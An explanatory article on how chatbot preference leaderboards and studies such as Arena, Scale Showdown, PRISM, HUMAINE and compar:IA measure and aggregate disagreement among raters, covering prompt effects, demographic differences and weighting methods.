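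They tested the idea on Anthropic's training data, in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They checked reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness votes and 25% for one trained on both. The hidden context here is the instruction raters followed, not their background, but the two kinds of judgment still merged into a score that reflects neither.

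Asking people to repeat a comparison would recover some of the lost information. Suppose 60% of raters would choose A over B 88 times out of 100, and the other 40% would choose A only twice. With one vote from each rater, A gets about 54%, the same as if every rater had a 54% chance of choosing A. But if each rater voted twice on the same task, their two votes would match about 86% of the time in the split population and only about 50% of the time in the uniform one. Aiyer and Shao prove that with enough repeats, models can be ranked by average strength of preference, which in this case puts B first. The number of repeats needed grows slowly as the models get closer, and in some of their simulations the method that needed the fewest comparisons averaged between one and about two per task. However, the calculation assumes that people who choose more consistently care more, and someone can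 pick the same answer every time without caring much about it.

### Looking for disagreement in Arena's votes

If Arena's votes reflected a single scale of quality, the odds between models would multiply. When model A beats B by two votes to one and B beats C by three to one, A should beat C by six to one. This rule follows from Luce's choice axiom (1959), which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Persistent departures from the rule would suggest that one score per model is not enough to explain the votes.

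In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) checked the rule on the same 57,477 votes that Huang and colleagues used. After Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, 4.2% of the variation in the results could not be reproduced by any set of scores. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. One score per model therefore does not fit these votes exactly, but the misfit is small, and it is less certain when ties count as half a win.

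Xing attributes the misfit in the real votes to raters' limited attention, not to disagreement among them. In one of his examples, every rater would agree on reflection that A is better than B and B is better than C, but the flaw in C is far easier to spot next to B than next to A. A wins about 60% of its votes against each of the others, and B wins 88% against C. Each majority is correct, yet the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. The vote totals almost match those in the Borda example, where a group of 60 raters disagreed with a group of 40. Xing acknowledges that pooling different raters and prompts could also have produced the misfit.

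In a larger test, Bakshi and colleagues sorted 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 by how closely the two models were related. The rule was least accurate for the most closely related pairs. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, enough to turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A smaller release of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

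This pattern counts somewhat against limited attention, which would make similar models harder to tell apart and their contests less decisive. Another possible explanation is that each person judges similar answers more reliably because the few differences between them are easy to weigh. A third is that raters disagree about something the related models share. For example, two models from one company might have a chatty style that half of raters love and half dislike. The better model might beat its sibling 62% of the time, since their shared style wouldn't affect the vote. Against a plain-style model from another company that is as weak as the sibling, it might win 92% of the votes from people who love chattiness and 18% from people who dislike it, for an average of only 55%.

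Both explanations predict that contests between related models will be more decisive, and Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena's data cannot separate the two. Telling them apart would require several votes from each person, on both related and unrelated models. The effect on the leaderboard is slight. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and correcting for the pattern moves no model by more than eight points or three places. The pattern matters more to a company that uses the scores to judge whether its new version beats the old one.

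Most people on Arena vote on prompts they wrote themselves, so differences between raters are mixed up with differences between requests. Bakshi and colleagues sorted the prompts into 20 topics and let each model's score vary by topic, and the pattern remained. But topics that broad group a beginner's question about a spreadsheet formula with a programmer's request to debug a database, and two models may compare quite differently on those two requests.

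## Separating what people ask from what they prefer

Raters usually write their own prompts, so if programmers and pensioners rank two models differently, they may have asked for different things, judged similar answers differently, or both.

### Three explanations for one gap

Suppose model A wins 64% of programmers' votes against model B but only 43% of pensioners' votes, and every prompt is about either code or everyday advice. Each explanation can produce exactly these totals:

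| Explanation | Group | Prompts about code | A's wins on code | A's wins on advice | A's wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Programmers | 80% | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| | Pensioners | 10% | 70% | 40% | 43% |
| Different tastes | Programmers | 50% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| | Pensioners | 50% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Both | Programmers | 80% | 68% | 48% | 64% |
| | Pensioners | 10% | 61% | 41% | 43% |

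When only the prompts differ, the groups agree completely that A is better at code and B at advice, so the gap is a prompt effect. When only the tastes differ, the groups ask for the same things but prefer different answers, which is a rater effect. In the mixed case, A would win 57% of pensioners' votes (0.8 × 61% + 0.2 × 41%) if they asked about code as often as programmers do. Prompts therefore account for 14 points of the 21-point gap, and taste for the other 7.

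Prompt effects and rater effects also need different remedies. Ranking models separately for code and advice would fully correct a prompt effect, even without knowing who had voted. It would not correct a pure rater effect, which only a breakdown by group can reveal. The two effects can also cancel out. If pensioners liked A more than programmers did on both kinds of prompt but mostly asked for advice, where A does worse, the two groups' overall scores for A could match.

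### What Arena's users ask

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes on 53 models from Arena's July 2025 release by subject. They had a language model describe each prompt, grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters, and arranged the clusters under 53 categories. Software and AI topics made up about 30% of the prompts. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner in 79% of those contests. Another 205 asked how many r's are in "strawberry", a popular trick question for chatbots, so at least some of Arena's voters are testing models rather than using them.

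The researchers then compared each category's ranking with the overall one, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage, but 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for web front ends and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The Chinese model MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in maths, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Moonshot's Kimi K2, also Chinese, fell 16 places on political and historical disputes, though this was based on few votes.

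Some of this movement is due to chance. An average category has about 2,600 votes, or roughly 70 decisive votes per model, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The researchers also ranked models by win rate, so a model could rank higher because it happened to face weaker opponents. Neither problem is likely to explain MiniMax-M1's 82% win rate in maths.

It is harder to say how much of the movement is a prompt effect, because people who ask about data processing probably work with data and may check the figures more carefully than other voters. Claude's rise could come from the task or from the people asking. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose and weight the categories they care about, which helps with prompt effects, but the votes within each category still come from whoever asked those questions.

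Raters' preferences can affect the result even when a prompt has one right answer. The researchers examined 2,143 maths problems on which two language models agreed about which answers were correct. In 23% of the problems, one answer was right and the other wrong, and users chose the right one only 74% of the time. When both answers were right, users picked a winner 56% of the time.

On political and historical disputes, the researchers found 81 decisive contests between an answer that took a position and one that set out several views. The answer that took a position won 54% of them, too close to half to indicate a preference. That split could come from voters who didn't care, or from two camps that each rewarded answers on their own side.

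### How taste varies with the prompt and the person

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, tries to estimate both effects from Arena's votes, using a method that economists developed to study the demand for products such as cars. In this draft paper, the value that rater i gets from model m's answer to prompt p is:

U(i, p, m) = β(i, p) · X(p, m) + ξ(m) + ε

X lists features of the answer, such as length and tables, and capabilities of the model, such as benchmark scores. ξ is any remaining quality of the model, and ε is chance. The weights β measure taste, and they have three parts:

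β(i, p) = β₀ + β₁ · h(p) + σν(i)

Here β₀ is the average taste, h(p) summarizes the prompt in three numbers, and ν(i) is the rater's deviation from the average, drawn from a normal distribution of width σ. Arena's style control includes only the β₀ term.

Caoui fitted this to 85,257 contests from 2024 and 2025, all in English. Voters' preferences varied a good deal with the prompt. Harder vocabulary and longer sentences helped on maths and code but hurt on most requests for practical guidance. Tables helped when people wanted information or guidance, but on writing tasks they made little difference and sometimes hurt. High scores on coding benchmarks helped a model on code and maths prompts but counted against it on at least half of writing, casual and information-seeking prompts.

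The estimates of σ show how much raters differ from one another on the same prompt. The last column below follows from the bell curve:

| Feature | Average taste | Spread between raters (σ) | Implied share who dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.09 | 1.18 | 47% |
| Longer answers | 0.69 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Tables | 0.21 | 0.85 | 40% |
| Bold text | 0.10 | 0.68 | 44% |
| Higher benchmark scores | 0.34 | 0.08 | Almost nobody |

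The rows use different units (a table is present or absent, while length is measured in standard deviations), so small differences between them mean little. But the contrast between style and capability is large. Nearly everyone prefers a more capable model, but raters split almost evenly over emojis, so a single emoji coefficient for all raters would be near zero.

Caoui concludes that differences between prompts matter more for capabilities and differences between raters matter more for style. For coding scores, the spread between prompts within a topic is 0.15 to 0.18, compared with 0.03 between raters. For tables, it is 0.19 to 0.30, compared with 0.97 between raters in the same version of the model.

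Holding style constant also changes the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest estimated quality, with Claude Opus 4 in thinking mode close behind, although no Claude model was in Jung and colleagues' top 20 by win rate. Claude's answers were shorter than its rivals' and rarely contained tables. The two samples differ, so style may not fully explain the change.

The estimates of disagreement between raters are less reliable than those for prompts. The 2025 release has only about 1.2 votes per session, and researchers cannot link one person's sessions. They can't tell an unusual taste from an unusual prompt when someone votes only once, and three numbers can't describe everything unusual about a prompt. The model therefore relies heavily on departures from the rule that odds multiply, which are interpreted as evidence of differing tastes. But the limited attention Xing describes, or the greater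 ease of comparing similar answers, could also produce them.

The model also cannot identify who holds which taste. It implies that 47% of raters dislike emojis, but they could be older people, programmers or a random mix. This limits what reweighting can do. Code and maths made up 21% of the English prompts on Arena but under 8% of ChatGPT conversations, according to figures Caoui takes from a study of ChatGPT use. Caoui could therefore reweight the prompts to match ChatGPT's, but could not reweight the raters, whom Caoui describes as unusually technical and perhaps more sensitive to formatting than most people.

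### The same models on four platforms

Another approach is to compare platforms with different raters. The French AI school aivancity reported the top five models in the 2025 ranking from compar:IA, the French government's site. The table lists these beside the other platforms' results. A dash means there is no comparable rank.

| Model | Arena, 2025 | Scale Showdown, 20 September 2025 | HUMAINE | compar:IA, late 2025 |
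|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st | 4th of 13 | 1st of 28 | Outside the top 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 8th | – | 2nd |
| Claude Opus 4 | Below 20th of 53, by win rate | 3rd | – | Outside the top 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | – | 2nd | 5th |
| Grok 4 | 3rd | – | In the group just below the top two | Outside the top 5 |

The difference between Scale AI's ranking and Arena's may not mean that Scale's contributors prefer Claude and Arena's public prefers Gemini. Scale AI also published its ranking without style control. In that version, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first, as on Arena and HUMAINE, and Claude Opus 4 dropped to sixth. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini from first to fourth. The raters and votes were the same in both versions, so for this model the choice of formula matters as much as the apparent gap between Showdown and the other two platforms.

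The platforms differ in nearly everything else as well:

| | Arena | Scale Showdown | HUMAINE | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rater's own; about a quarter on code | From everyday chats; 12% on code | Rater's own topic; 72% seek information, 2% technical help | 89% in French; 32% on science, technology or education |
| Interface | Two anonymous models; vote at any turn | Comparison appears mid-chat, and one answer comes from the model already in use | At least three turns; the same messages go to both models | Votes on conversations and reactions to single messages |
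| Incentive | Free use | Free use | £9 an hour | Free use; often part of a lesson |
| Model settings | Some versions have a fixed thinking budget | Unedited output from developers' interfaces, mostly on default settings | Default settings through OpenRouter, a resale service | OpenRouter, Hugging Face and similar services |
| Ranking method | Bradley-Terry with style control | Bradley-Terry with controls for length, formatting and loading time | Bradley-Terry with a term for ties and census weights | Bradley-Terry on votes and reactions |

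The leaderboards also differ in which models they compare and which versions they test. For example, Showdown tested a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the name "DeepSeek V3" covers more than one release.

A single platform can pair models in several ways. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that 72% of compar:IA's decisive votes on French prompts came from randomly chosen pairs of models, and 19% came from pairs that users had picked themselves. Those users knew which two models were competing, but not which model had written which answer.

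compar:IA's top model was Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral. French readers may like its style, or it may simply write better French. But Magistral Medium, another Mistral model, was in the group just below HUMAINE's top two, so Mistral's models don't need French voters to do well. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe their own ranking as indicative and name the prompts, the population and self-selection as influences on it. They expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through Pix, a French digital-skills programme. That would change the raters and the prompts at the same time.

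### Why Scale's users ranked GPT-5 low

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a post of 20 November 2025, reported that users had ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 far below its standing on capability tests. The ranking had 22 entries, including several versions of GPT-5:

| Version | With style control | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat, the non-reasoning version in ChatGPT | 1st | 3rd |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 14th | 18th |
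| GPT-5, medium effort (the default) | 19th | 18th |
| GPT-5, high effort | 21st | 20th |

The same raters put one version of GPT-5 first and another 21st, so anyone comparing platforms has to establish which version each one tested. Much of the spread between effort levels also depends on Scale's adjustment for response time. Its raters tended to favour slower answers, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought, and the adjustment removes that advantage. Caoui found that Arena's voters liked reasoning models less than their benchmark scores would predict, and suggests that slowness is the reason. This explanation remains a guess because Arena's released votes do not include response times.

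Scale AI checked two other explanations. The first was the mix of prompts, since OpenAI had designed this version of GPT-5 largely for coding and work as an agent. In a separate ranking of 18 entries, the default GPT-5 came 16th on code and 14th on everything else, so more coding prompts would not have helped it. The second was that interrupting ordinary chats had affected the judgments. To test this, Scale asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with its rivals, and collected more than 800 judgments. GPT-5 lost most of its contests against 11 of 12 opponents, winning only 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

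These checks make the topic and the chat setting less likely explanations. They don't show that Scale's raters have unusual tastes, because nobody had a different group rate the same answers. Formatting is another possible explanation, since Scale had already found that two other OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text through the developer interface and ranked lower as a result.

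### Designs that isolate the rater

The most direct design is to show several groups the same prompts and answers, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the raters. The samples need to be large. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups for one pair of answers is about 7 percentage points, as big as the taste effect in the mixed example. About 1,500 per group would reduce it to 4, and using many prompts would reduce it further. The drawback is that people judge answers to questions they did not ask. A pensioner may have no preference between two database scripts, and only the person who wrote a vague request knows what it meant.

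Researchers can control for topic using existing votes, either by comparing groups within each topic or by reweighting the topics so that every group has the same mix, as in the 57% calculation above. The PRISM researchers have analysed topics by group, and Scale has compared professions with topic held constant. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) goes further. It lets each model's score depend on the prompt itself and measures how uncertain the resulting rank is.

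These controls work only as well as the topic categories they use. Three counts of software prompts in roughly the same Arena votes from 2025 gave 13% (Caoui, English only), 26% (LMArena) and 30% (Jung and colleagues, who included AI topics). Prompts also differ within any topic, as with the spreadsheet formula and the database. The HUMAINE formula in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* has no term for topic. If older participants ask more about health, its estimate of the age effect will partly reflect how well each model answers health questions.

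Repeated judgments by the same person separate lasting taste from chance. If each person judges answers to several prompts, and several people judge the answers to each prompt, researchers can estimate how much of the variation comes from the prompt, how much from the person, and how much from neither. This would also test Caoui's estimates. Suppose each rater chooses twice, on unrelated prompts, between two otherwise equal answers of which only one has emojis. If the emoji estimate is right, about 61% of raters should choose the same way both times, compared with about 50% if nobody has a lasting taste for or against emojis. A thousand raters would be enough to tell those figures apart.

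## Differences by age, ethnicity, politics and region

Two large studies recorded enough about their raters to rank models separately for different groups. PRISM included people from dozens of countries. HUMAINE covers only the United States and Britain but has far more people in each group. Participants in both studies chose what to talk about, so differences between groups' rankings may reflect their prompts as well as their tastes.

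### How PRISM collected its ratings

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They collected the data in November and December 2023, so the 21 models rated, which include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, are long out of date. The study is still useful because it shows how far the rankings moved when the raters changed.

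All participants came through Prolific, the company behind HUMAINE, and earned £9 an hour. About 300 people in the United States and another 300 in Britain roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The rest came from 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar share. Even so, the whole sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

Participants filled in a survey about their background and values. They were then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people in their community disagree about. Four models answered each opening message in 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The 1,396 participants held 8,011 conversations.

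A slider records how much better one answer is, which a pairwise vote does not. But two people who like an answer equally may score it 70 and 50. So the researchers converted the ratings into pairwise contests for their rankings. The answer with the higher score won, and a gap of five points or less counted as a tie.

### What PRISM's participants talked about

Software sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and left the rest unassigned. For each topic, Kirk and colleagues estimated how much belonging to a group changed a person's chance of raising it, holding other characteristics and the type of conversation constant. About 11% of these effects were statistically significant, at a threshold that 1% would meet by chance alone. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people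 did. Black participants raised climate change less often than white participants. Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region did.

Most group effects did not pass the test, and different groups often asked the same things. Among small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people all asked whether God exists.

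Some participants received identical answers to identical prompts, so any differences in their scores came from the raters. Eight people typed "hello" and got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their average scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. In the few cases where one person rated the same answer more than once, the scores typically differed by one point. People therefore disagree far more with one another than with themselves, although some of that disagreement may come from how they use the slider.

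### PRISM's rankings by region

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models with a method related to Google's original formula for ranking web pages. It starts with any model as the provisional winner and picks a random challenger in each round. The challenger replaces the winner with a probability equal to its share of wins against that model. After many rounds, each model's score is the share of rounds it spent as the provisional winner.

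The researchers ranked the models using 1,246 participants who held equal numbers of each type of conversation, and then ranked them again for each region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. Meta's Llama 7B dropped seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa.

Moves of seven places out of 21 look large, but small samples can produce big moves by themselves. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, over and over, the top ten models came out nearly level, and almost any of them could rank high in a given draw. The reason is how thinly 100 people cover 210 possible pairs of models:

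| | All 1,246 participants | 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | 35,320 | 2,835 |
| Contests per pair of models | 168 | 14 |
| Margin of error on one pair's win rate | 8 percentage points | 26 percentage points |

Only about 900 people came from outside the two census samples, and they were spread over several regions, so each of those regional rankings probably depends on one or two hundred people. The reported changes in rank are also each model's largest rise and fall across many subgroups, and when many noisy changes are compared, the largest is usually partly due to luck. Comparing the regional changes with those in random groups of the same size would be the right way to test for this. Without that comparison, PRISM is good evidence that rankings from small groups are unstable, but weaker evidence that Africans liked Mistral 7B more than other people did.

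Kirk and colleagues also applied their method to Arena votes on the 14 models that the two datasets shared. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and some small open models did better. PRISM's wider range of people is one possible reason, but its participants also talked about abortion and religion more than code, and its 50-word limit took away the advantage of long answers. Refusals also mattered, because an answer that declined to engage scored about nine points lower than a similar one that engaged, and models are more likely to refuse a controversial prompt than a request for a Python script.

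### Letting one group choose the model for another

Kirk and colleagues used their American sample to simulate a company choosing one model for everyone by asking a panel. They drew a panel at random, found the model it rated highest on average, and checked how highly a wider population had rated that model. They repeated the draw many times with panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the whole American sample, and with panels of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

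Smaller panels more often picked a model that the population liked less. Panels of men did worse for the population than mixed panels of the same size, which were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction. The choices of all-white panels did slightly better than those of representative panels for the American sample as a whole, but worse for people who were not white. The British sample showed broadly the same patterns.

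The design favors representative panels, however, because the same few hundred people supplied the ratings used to choose the model and to measure satisfaction with it. A mixed panel includes some of the women whose satisfaction is measured, while a panel of men includes none. Even if men and women had identical tastes, chance variation in the ratings would make the men's choice look a little worse for women. Using half of the participants to choose the model and the other half to measure satisfaction would remove this advantage.

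The researchers also note that they cannot tell whether the panels differed in taste or only in the conversations they held. The panels chose only among finished models. Training a new model on each panel's ratings might produce larger or smaller differences.

When the most popular model was among the four on screen, participants in the American sample chose it 45% of the time on average, compared with 25% for a random pick. Its share could only be lower against all 20 rivals at once. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. They may well be right, but the 45% figure would be much the same if everyone had identical tastes and each model sometimes gave the best answer.

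### How HUMAINE's formula handles groups

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, describes HUMAINE, which covers 28 models and 23,404 participants, about 16 times as many as PRISM. Prolific recruited participants from 22 groups, or strata, in the United States and Britain. Each country had three age bands and four ethnic groups, along with political affiliations, three in the United States and five in Britain. A young Hispanic Democrat belongs to three strata and could take part once for each. Participants talked to two anonymous models, compared them on four qualities and named an overall winner.

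Prolific's researchers fitted one formula, with several parts, to all the votes rather than computing a separate ranking for each stratum. Separate rankings would be simple to compute, but they would be noisy and would not show whether a young Democrat's vote reflected youth or politics.

The first part is a skill score, θ, that each model has for everyone. The second is a set of adjustments, which raise or lower a model's score for raters of a given age, ethnicity or political affiliation. For a particular rater, model A's lead over model B is:

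η = (θA − θB) + 0.58 × (A's three adjustments − B's three adjustments)

The factor 0.58, or one over the square root of three, keeps three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The third part is a tie term, ν, which is larger for questions that people find harder to decide. The chances of each result are then:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

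Suppose A's skill score is 0.05 higher than B's and only age matters. With ν at 0.22, which makes one contest in ten between equal models a tie, the formula might give:

| Rater's age | A's adjustment relative to B's | Lead η | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | +0.15 | 0.14 | 51% | 10% | 39% |
| 35–54 | +0.10 | 0.11 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 55 and over | −0.25 | −0.09 | 41% | 10% | 49% |

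The adjustments must come from limited data, so the formula uses partial pooling, which pulls each group's result towards the average for everyone. The pull is stronger when the group's data are noisier and when groups of that kind differ less. Suppose a model scores 40 Elo points above its average in one age band, the typical chance error is 30 points, and age bands typically differ by 20. Partial pooling would keep about 12 of the 40 points. If the chance error were only 10 points, it would keep 32.

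*HUMAINE* (2025), Prolific's launch post, describes a formula with a separate setting for how much groups differ on each axis (age, ethnicity and politics). The votes determine how high each setting goes. Before any votes come in, the formula assumes that groups barely differ, with a typical adjustment of only about 17 Elo points.

The last step, post-stratification, averages each model's adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the population, and adds the result to the model's skill score. In the example, a population that is 30% young, 32% middle-aged and 38% older gives model A a lead of 0.04, or about 14 Elo points.

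The software repeats all this for many sets of scores that fit the votes about equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 95.6% of them.

### Age mattered most

A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The average difference was 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity.

The effect of age is clearest for Magistral Medium. It ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older raters and led among them in both countries. According to the launch post, which used an earlier version of the data, group differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. This is true of the census-weighted result, in which Gemini has a clear lead, but not of every age group, since a leaderboard open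 only to young Americans would have had a different winner.

Older people also declared more ties. When choosing an overall winner, the youngest group declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons and the oldest group in 12.5%. The gap was wider when they judged how well the models did the task and reasoned, with ties rising from 32% to 39%. On communication style, ties stayed between 17% and 20% at every age. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* suggests that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. They may also have asked for things that are easier to check, such as a working formula or a fact they already knew.

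What raters were asked to judge made a much bigger difference than their age did. Only 10% of comparisons had no overall winner, but 65% were ties on trust, ethics and safety. It is more likely that many conversations never raised these issues than that the leading models are about equally safe. A rater who has asked two models for a recipe, for example, has little basis for comparing their ethics.

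### How much of the difference is real

Some rank shift would appear even if all groups had the same tastes. Many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, so small random changes in their scores can reorder them. Each stratum had 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, roughly 130 to 190 per model. Without pooling, a model's win rate in one stratum would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, equivalent to more than 50 Elo points.

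Noise is unlikely to explain why age matters most. Prolific split the sample into six groups by age but eight by ethnicity and eight by politics, so the age groups are, if anything, larger and their rankings less noisy. Yet rankings shift about twice as much on average by age as by ethnicity or politics. Magistral's decline with age also appears in both countries. Whether ethnicity or politics matters more is much less certain. In the launch post, which covered 27 models, ethnic groups disagreed more than political ones, but in the later paper political groups disagreed slightly more.

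Some outside evidence on ethnicity comes from Khalaf and colleagues at Harvard, who used the HUMAINE votes to choose a mix of models instead of a single winner. They gave increasing weight to whichever ethnic group the mix served worst, then tested the mix on votes they had set aside. On those votes, the worst-served groups did better and the best-served groups did slightly worse. The improvement probably would not have carried over to new votes if the differences between groups were pure noise.

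The cause of the age effect is less clear. Part of it may come from differences in what people asked about, since the formula has no term for topic and about 13% of the conversations concerned health. The study's strata also leave out gender and education. Older adults in both countries are less likely than younger ones to have a degree, so education may explain part of the apparent age effect.

The formula also assumes that group effects add up, so that being over 55 changes a rater's preferences by the same amount whether that person votes Labour or Conservative. Prolific's researchers checked this assumption with tie rates, and found that combinations of groups accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation between cells, after allowing for each group separately. The 50% figure, for politics and ethnicity in Britain, is uncertain because one cell, Black supporters of Reform UK, had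 only 26 observations. A tie rate based on so few observations has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is larger than the biggest departure from the assumption in that comparison, 8.5 points.

This check also measures how often people declare a tie, not which model they prefer. Two groups could tie equally often and still favour opposite models. Testing the assumption properly would take many more votes for each combination of age, ethnicity and politics. When the researchers split the data by all three at once, nearly half of the combinations had fewer than 100 observations.

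### What census weights can't correct

Post-stratification works well if the people recruited from each group resemble the rest of that group. If they don't, it can make matters worse.

Suppose 60% of regular AI users prefer model A, whatever their age, and only 40% of other people do. Among all adults over 55, 40% are regular users, but on a paid online panel 80% of the over-55s are:

| | Regular AI users | Prefer model A |
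|---|---|---|
| Over-55s on the panel | 80% | 56% |
| All over-55s | 40% | 48% |

The panel puts the wrong model ahead for this age group. Giving the panel's older members more weight to make up for their underrepresentation increases the effect of this error. To correct it, the organiser would need to know who uses AI regularly, both on the panel and in the population, and a census doesn't record that.

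People who sign up for paid online studies tend to be better educated and more familiar with AI than the public, even when the panel matches the census on age, sex and ethnicity. In late 2023, only 10% of PRISM's participants said they were not at all familiar with AI language models. Kirk and colleagues warn that their national samples are too small to be representative on characteristics they did not measure. Recruiting more people from the same panel would reduce the margins of error but would not remove the bias in who signs up.

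Weighting is difficult even for the characteristics that HUMAINE measures. The American and British censuses don't record party support, so HUMAINE's political weights must come from sources such as polls or election results, which have their own errors. Large weights also make results less precise. If older people make up 10% of a sample of 1,000 but 40% of the population, each older person's vote is counted four times, and the result is only about as precise as one from 500 evenly weighted people. HUMAINE largely avoids this problem by recruiting similar numbers for every stratum, which is expensive.

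Three Prolific employees wrote the HUMAINE paper. Prolific sells human evaluations and preference data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding that open voting sites miss important group differences. PRISM is an academic project, but it also used Prolific's panel, and Andrew Gordon, who co-wrote HUMAINE, advised its team. The two studies would therefore share any bias that comes from the kind of person who joins Prolific. On the other hand, Prolific has released HUMAINE's votes, which let the Harvard group analyse them, and it has played down the importance of demographics in more recent statements.

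### HUMAINE in 2026

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026. Newer Gemini models took the top three places in its preference ranking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was still fifth. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* mentions new participants from regions including Asia-Pacific and the Middle East, but the 22 core groups are still American and British.

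This time Prolific emphasized country more than age. DeepSeek's models and the leading model from Qwen, the AI line of the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain. Claude Opus and the chat versions of GPT ranked three to four places higher in Britain. Prolific attributes this to Americans tending to prefer substance and the British style, but people in the two countries may also have asked for different things.

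The gap between countries is smaller than it seems when compared with the earlier figure for age. A model that ranks four places higher in one country than in the other is only about two places from its average rank, while the 2.8 places for age measured the distance from the overall rank. The new list is also nearly twice as long, so a difference of one place means less. Prolific also picked these models because they showed the split.

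The same report states that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge. Such small effects can still produce a gap of four places because a ranking averages thousands of votes. If 51% of Americans and 49% of Britons prefer one model to another, knowing someone's nationality barely helps predict their vote. But the model's score differs by about 14 Elo points between the two countries, which is enough to move it past several rivals in the middle of a leaderboard, where scores are close together.

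## How much disagreement demographics explain

Prolific's 1% figure describes single judgments. Most research on single judgments comes from tasks other than comparing chatbots, mainly rating how offensive a comment is or how safe a chatbot's reply is. In most of these studies, several people, often dozens, rate the same item, so their disagreement can't come from having asked for different things, as it can on Arena.

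### Splitting up disagreement

Counting how often two raters give the same answer isn't enough, because some of that agreement is luck. Two people who each call 90% of replies safe, choosing at random, will agree 82% of the time. Agreement coefficients correct for this. A common one, Krippendorff's alpha, is:

α = 1 − (disagreement between raters of the same item) / (disagreement between ratings drawn at random from all items)

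Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Suppose half of all ratings are "unsafe", so that two ratings drawn at random differ 50% of the time. If two raters of the same reply differ 38% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.38/0.50, or 0.24.

Alpha measures how much people disagree but not why. For that, researchers divide up the variance, the average squared distance of ratings from their mean. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, write the rating that person i gives item j as:

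H(i, j) = β₀ + u(i) + v(j) + ε(i, j)

Here β₀ is the overall average, u(i) is how severe the rater is in general, and v(j) is how harmful the item seems to raters overall. The error term ε covers the rest, including chance and the rater's particular reaction to the item. Adding terms for age, gender and ethnicity shows how much of u(i) raters share with others in their demographic group.

Suppose two equally large groups rate harm from 1 to 5. Group A averages 3.1 and group B averages 2.9:

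| Source of variance | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.50 | 33% |
| Group | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| Differences between raters in the same group | 0.24 | 16% |
| Error | 0.75 | 50% |

With 1,000 people from each group giving one rating each, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.09, so the gap of 0.2 would be too large to dismiss as noise. But if severity follows a bell curve, about a third of group B is more severe than the average member of group A. When one person from each group rates the same item, A's rating is higher only about 56% of the time, and the best single guess for a rating from either group is 3.

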